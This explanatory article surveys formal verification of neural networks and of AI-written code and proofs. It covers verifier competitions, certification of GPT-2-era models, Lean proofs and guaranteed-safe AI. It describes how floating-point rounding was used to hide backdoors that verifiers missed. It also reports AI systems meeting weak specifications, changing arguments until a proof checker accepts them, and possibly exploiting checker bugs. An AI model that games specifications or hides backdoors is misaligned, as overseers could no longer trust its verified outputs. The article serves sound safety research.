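| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Small changes to an image don't change its label | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Same | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters alone doesn't determine the difficulty. Some of the VGGNet16 tasks allow changes to only one pixel, while the transformer tasks allow every pixel to change slightly. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The shares also depend on the choice of tasks. The CIFAR-100 and transformer sets leave out images that a simple method could already verify. Both sets allow only 100 seconds per task, so some unsolved tasks might only need more time.

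Networks can also be trained to make verification easier. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and checked each on 10,000 test images. One network for small colour images labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0%, α,β-CROWN also proved that the label would stay correct under any change of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the proven share was 35.5%. Across all six networks, 5% of the checks had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

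### Wrong verdicts

Five of the 13 tools had no results marked wrong on the main track. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94 and Agate had 955. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they don't measure how often a tool declared an unsafe network safe. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

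The counts may also leave out false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they mark a proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. Nobody found a counterexample, but the designers had already removed the images on which a standard attack succeeds. They warn that this task set may not expose unsound tools.

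Another entrant, SobolBox, searches for violations of a rule and declares the rule proved if the outputs it finds are far enough from breaking it. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound. SobolBox still solved every task in two of the sets, and only two of its results were marked wrong.

Some task sets are therefore built with known answers. Edoardo Manino turned 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, half of which have a violation. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100. SoundnessBench contains planted violations that ordinary attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 SoundnessBench tasks, and its answer to the other was its only result marked wrong.

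### Rounding can undo a proof

Most verifiers reason about a network as if it calculated with real numbers, but computers round. Common 32-bit arithmetic can't store 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. The sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

therefore comes out as 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and as 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. If the computer does the subtraction first, the result is 1 in both. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs.

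Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to hide backdoors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One neuron computes the sum, and its result determines whether the network works normally or gives wrong labels. One backdoored version was right on 98.11% of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a GPU, was right on 0.11% of images when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in groups of ten.

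The researchers tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All of them missed both the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of three backdoors that depend on the order of addition. The latter didn't activate in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried, although some possible order of addition would trigger it. The verifiers' proofs were correct for the ideal network but not for the one people would run.

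An attacker has to build these networks on purpose. In an ordinary network, rounding mostly matters for inputs very close to the point where the label changes. VNN-COMP has to score such cases. A tool that finds a counterexample gets full points even if the counterexample breaks the rule only when the organisers allow an error of 0.0001 in the output, but that counterexample doesn't count against a tool that proved the rule.

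Astrée accounts for rounding, and network verifiers could too. Szász and colleagues suggest running the network in a fixed order with fixed rounding rules, and making the verifier follow the same steps. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) suggests networks with quantized values, which avoid floating-point numbers. Either method restricts how the network can be run and may make it slower.

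### What researchers have certified about language models

The text tasks in VNN-COMP, called safeNLP, use networks with only about 4,000 parameters. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the small network uses to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each question, a box encloses the lists produced from generated paraphrases, and the network must label every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 tasks, but it proved that the network met this requirement in only 418 and found violations in the other 662.

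A violation here may not correspond to any sentence, because most points in the box don't. A proof doesn't cover a paraphrase that falls outside the box, and it doesn't show that the language model turned the sentence into suitable numbers.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certified properties of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, including which earlier word an attention head (a part of the model) focuses on. Other researchers had found that two heads in the smallest GPT-2 both detect repeated names. When Zhang and colleagues allowed tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt, they could certify which word one head focuses on for all 60 test prompts, but they could do this for the other head on only one prompt.

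The changes are much smaller than replacing a word. The usual ranges extend only 3–7% of the way to the nearest different token, so they contain no other actual prompt. For results that involve several layers, the method also relies on an error estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor. A set of 450 trials produced no counterexample, but a sampled estimate is weaker than a proof. On a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample.

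Current verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model" when a model has billions of parameters, so Ladner and Althoff (2026) check one layer at a time in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They study simplified networks whose features are easier to interpret, which researchers use as stand-ins for parts of a language model. For models of up to about 2 billion parameters, Ladner and Althoff calculate how far a stand-in can differ from the original when words are replaced with synonyms.

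They found large gaps, especially in later layers of GPT-2. Special training reduced the proven limit on the gap by about 90% for one layer, but even then only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest. Part of the problem lies in GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next token in 21% of cases. In those cases, even a more powerful verifier couldn't prove that the prediction stays the same.

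*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) changes the model to make a proof possible. It replaces one mechanism in a GPT-2-sized model with a short symbolic program and verifies its behaviour on 1,280 prompts. The result applies to the modified model, not to the original GPT-2.

### One prompt at a time

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) worked with much larger models, of 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. They ran each model and added up the probabilities of its possible responses to a single prompt, rather than trying to bound the calculations inside it.

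The method builds a tree of responses token by token, always extending the most probable unfinished one. A checking program accepts or rejects each complete response. Suppose the accepted responses have a total probability of 70%, the rejected ones 5%, and the unfinished ones 25%. The chance of an acceptable response is then between 70% and 95%, however the unfinished ones turn out.

If the user requires a 99% chance, this already proves that the prompt is risky. Proving that a prompt meets the requirement takes far more work, because the probabilities of the accepted responses must add up to at least 99%. That may be feasible for short answers, but the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, and the probability of a long answer may be spread over very many wordings.

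Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. With the same budget, their method certified as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a method based on random sampling. They also drew prompts from a collection of adversarial instructions and estimated, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the collection was risky for every model and every task. This statistical estimate does not prove whether any particular prompt is risky.

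| Work | Largest model, in parameters | What a certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP tasks | 4,000 | One label for a box around paraphrases |
| Zhang and colleagues | 355 million | Changes smaller than replacing a token |
| Ladner and Althoff | About 2 billion | The gap between one layer and its stand-in |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 70 billion | The chance of an acceptable response to one prompt |

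### Rules that nobody can write down yet

A verifier needs a precise rule to check, however much computing power it has. "Small changes to this image do not change its label" is easy to write as a formula. The network must give the original label to every image x that differs from the original by at most 2 brightness levels at each pixel. No such formula exists yet for "the answer is honest". It would have to compare what a model writes with what the model represents as true. The stand-ins that Ladner and Althoff studied were unreliable, which shows how hard it is to read the second of these from a network.

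Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification". They use the checking program each benchmark provides, which may search for forbidden text or be another language model. Their guarantee is relative to that program, so a harmful response counts as acceptable if the program accepts it.

Even so, safeNLP's designers expect partial rules to be useful. They cite EU legislation that requires chatbots to tell users who ask that they aren't human, and argue that developers should guarantee this, formally if possible. They also suggest using small verified networks as filters in front of larger models. A disclosure rule covers only a small part of good behaviour, but people can agree on it without first agreeing on what honesty or harm means.

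Großmann argues that human values differ and change, which is a reason for doubt. The argument applies less to a narrow rule such as disclosure than to a general requirement to do no harm, but if Großmann is right, no list of narrow rules would amount to the general requirement.

A system can also satisfy a partial rule in a useless way. A classifier that gives every image the same label passes every test of robustness to small changes. Ladner and Althoff describe a similar case, in which a stand-in for the model shows the same harmless features for every input. Its interpretation would be perfectly stable even if the underlying model were unsafe, so they also require the stand-in to match the model's calculations. Measuring accuracy on labelled images would reveal the useless classifier, but a similar check for a rule about honesty would first require someone to supply reliable labels of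 which answers are honest.

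## Machine-checked proofs for code and mathematics written by AI

A verifier for neural networks analyses the model itself, but another approach checks only the model's outputs. The model supplies a proof with each output, and a small trusted program checks the proof. The model can be unreliable or even hostile, because the checker rejects false proofs. AI systems now write such proofs for famous theorems and for thousands of short programs.

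### Programs that arrive with a proof

In proof-carrying code, a program comes with a proof that it obeys a safety policy set by the host computer. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* proposed this in 1997 for computers that run programs from untrusted sources. The proposed BCF extension to the eBPF verifier is based on the same idea.

The same method can guarantee that a program gives correct results. Here is one that adds up the numbers from 1 to n:

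```
s = 0, i = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    s = s + i
```

Suppose the producer claims that s always ends as n(n + 1)/2 for any whole number n ≥ 0. To prove it, the producer supplies an invariant, a fact that is true every time the program reaches the loop test. Here the invariant is that s = i(i + 1)/2 and i is at most n. It holds at the start, when s and i are both 0. If it holds before a pass, the new s is i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, the same formula for the new i. The loop ends only when i is no longer below n, so i must equal n, and the claim follows. The loop does end, because n − i falls on every pass.

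Although finding an invariant can take insight, this one can be checked with a little algebra. Every step in a fully formal proof must follow from earlier steps by a rule from a fixed list, so a program can check each step in turn and stop after the last.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker only has to decide whether a given finite text is a correct proof, not whether an arbitrary program is safe. It rejects any program submitted without such a proof. As with Pérez-Acle's rulebooks, some safe programs will never be accepted, but a producer can often write a different program for the same job.

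### A compiler with a proof

CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, comes with one proof about the compiler instead of a separate proof for each program it translates. The proof establishes that if CompCert translates a C program, and the program does nothing that the language leaves undefined, the resulting assembly code behaves as the C code prescribes.

In 2011, Yang, Regehr and colleagues published tests of C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They found bugs in CompCert that made it silently produce wrong code, but these were in parts that the proof didn't cover. According to a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), they found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no wrong-code errors in the latest development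 version of CompCert at the time.

Nobody has proved a comparable theorem about a large language model, so the proofs have to cover its individual outputs.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the release consisted of a four-page note and source code for the proof assistant Lean, without a paper. The code had about 17 million lines.

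A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. They used four criteria from a blog post of the previous week, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and experts had already vetted it.
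2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it.

The formal statement is that if zeta is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes when exported for other checkers. The checker nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and a newer one, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. An older version of con-leche neither accepted nor rejected the proof because it contained a kind of definition that version didn't support.

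A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true without explaining why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems and still unfinished in its November 22 version. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements without fully proving any of them. On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Six checkers accepted it, so nobody has to read it to know that the hypothesis is true.

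### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker can't tell whether the formal statement is the one its author had in mind. Xena gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, here in ordinary notation:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This statement looks right but is false, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An attempt to prove it would fail and reveal the mistake. An error that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will pass.

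In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code. Xena estimates that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper announces a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary.

Reading a formal statement can be a lot of work. The one for the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and according to Xena, nobody is known to claim to have checked them all carefully. The Riemann hypothesis was easier because Mathlib already contained the definitions.

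In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof it accompanied. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, but the written proof may contain an error that the Lean version avoids.

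Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical texts is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a method that works in every case. It doesn't stop mathematicians from agreeing on what a particular statement means.

### Errors in the checker

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. The kernel failed to examine one part of certain definitions, which made it possible to prove anything. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the disproof because of a separate bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug.

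*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) argues that a second proof checker is a burden and may fail when it is needed. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two bugs, one of which had already been fixed by the author of the independent checker nanoda. An AI-assisted search later found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught them all. A second checker is therefore useful, but only if it is up to date.

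In October, Lean began to include con-leche, a checker with its own correctness proof. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) says the proof shows that con-leche can't accept a contradiction, provided that a version of set theory is consistent. The proof needs some assumption of this kind because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency.

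A bug in the compiler could still make con-leche give a wrong verdict, so Breitner used AI to translate it into a second programming language and prove that the translation follows the same method. The same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. A host that accepts programs from an untrusted AI still can't assume that the AI won't try.

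### How often models can prove code correct

A program's specification usually contains a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes the required result. Some benchmarks supply the code and specification and require only a proof. Others also require the code, or provide only an English description and require the specification, code and proof.

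In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models received a specification and had to write code and a proof that the code met it. They succeeded on 82.2% of tasks in Dafny (a language with a built-in verifier), 44.2% in Verus (a verifier for Rust), and 26.8% in Lean.

Proof writing has improved very quickly since then. *VeriContest* (2026), published in May, contains about 1,000 competitive-programming problems in Rust. The best results were 97.51% for writing code but only 13.82% for proving given code correct. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,007 programs correct in Lean, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. The comparison isn't fair, because the earlier models had one attempt, while Opus could make up to 40 and test ideas between them. But Opus also did well with Verus, the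 benchmark's own verifier. It proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, in up to ten attempts each, although it might have seen those proofs in training.

In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) report that their system, which uses Claude Fable 5, settled all 189 problems in an older benchmark called VERINA. They wanted harder tasks, so they translated Rust programs into Lean and had an AI write new statements about them. The proofs had to deal with details such as numbers too large for their variables. With 30 minutes for each statement, the system proved 1,054 out of 2,000, though some of the others may be false.

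Writing whole projects with proofs is also difficult. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents 43 Lean projects built from real software, with up to 203 specifications each. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. Many of the rest required facts about how several parts of a program work together. In five cases, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, slower one and proved the replacement correct.

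*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested models on 100 proofs from existing Lean projects. *P³* (2026) required models to write both code and proofs for single functions.

| Work | Model | Task | What the model writes | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VeriContest*, May 2026 | Best of ten | Rust problems, in Verus | Proof | 13.82% |
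| | Best of ten | Same | Specification, code and proof | 6.76% |
| *P³*, August | Claude Opus 4.7 | VERINA functions, in Lean | Code and proof | 74.6% |
| Ye and colleagues, August | GPT-5.5 | Whole projects, in Lean | Code and proof | 27 of 43 |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, October | Claude Opus 5.5 | VeriContest's Rust problems, in Lean | Proof | All 1,007 |
| Ganguly and colleagues, October | Claude Fable 5 | New statements about Rust code, in Lean | Proof | 52.7% |
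| Lwin, October | Several | Parts of larger projects, in Lean | Proof | 93–100 of 100 |

Excluding proofs that use extra axioms lowers Lwin's figures to between 82 and 89. These axioms can come from the projects themselves, for example when an author has left a gap in an earlier proof and had Lean accept it.

The results for code and proof together come from models older than those available in December 2026. These results probably understate what current models can do, because the results for proofs alone rose quickly.

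### Specifications that wrong programs satisfy

Suppose we ask for a program that returns the largest number in a non-empty list, such as 7 for the list 5, 3, 7.

| Specification | A wrong program that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | Always return 0 |
| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | Find the largest number and add 1 |
| The same, and the result is in the list | None |

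*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses the specification in the top row as an example of one that is too weak. It also repeats an earlier method for generating verified Dafny code, using Claude Opus 4.7. On one benchmark, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the outputs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. These programs weren't necessarily wrong, but Dafny had checked little more than that they would finish without certain errors. Reporting the result as "99% verified" would therefore be very misleading.

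Their own system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Many of these programs probably had specifications that allowed wrong results, though errors in translation or in the tests could also have caused failures.

Tests can expose a weak specification if they include wrong results that the specification should reject, as the tests in *VeriContest* do. A specification can also be impossible to satisfy. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program meets a given specification, and this revealed errors that human reviewers had missed.

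An AI that writes both the program and the specification can choose a specification that is easy to meet. Ganguly and colleagues therefore have a separate agent write each statement and don't let the prover change it. For a safety policy, people would want to write the specification themselves, or at least read it. But many outputs, such as medical advice or a meeting summary, have no formal specification that anyone could write, for the same reasons that honesty is hard to specify for a neural network.

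### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending proofs from programs and theorems to actions in the world. A guaranteed safe system has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

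For example, suppose an AI controls a pump that fills a 100-litre tank. According to the world model, the pump adds at most 2 litres a minute and nothing else adds water. The specification is that the tank never overflows. If the AI decides once a minute whether to run the pump, and runs it only when the tank holds 98 litres or less, a short proof shows that the AI meets the specification. But if rain can get into the tank, the tank may overflow even though the proof is correct.

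The world model doesn't have to be complete. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it should include more possibilities than can really occur, where this is feasible, much as Astrée uses intervals that are too wide. We could assume that up to 3 litres of rain might fall into the tank each minute, and so cover the tank and stop the pump once it holds more than 95 litres. This makes the guarantee safer but leaves less of the tank usable. A model that allowed for every conceivable event would rule out almost every action.

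Uncertainty about the model also limits how strong a guarantee can be. If the chance of a violation is at most ε when the model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong is δ, then the total chance of a violation is at most

ε + δ.

Even if a verifier shows that ε is one in a million, a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important keeps the upper bound on the total risk at about 1%. The proposal allows for several world models with different probabilities, but this helps only if one of them is close enough to the truth.

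Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough models for the most serious risks. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that strong guarantees are unrealistic for threats that involve systems such as human biology, because nobody can model a body precisely or measure its exact state. The objection is much weaker for pumps, power grids and software, where engineers already use models they have tested for years.

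AI systems have become far better at finding proofs since 2024, which makes the verifier's job easier. They may also help write world models, but only observation and experiment can show whether a world model is accurate. Accuracy is hardest to check for actions whose effects depend on how people respond, such as sending an email.
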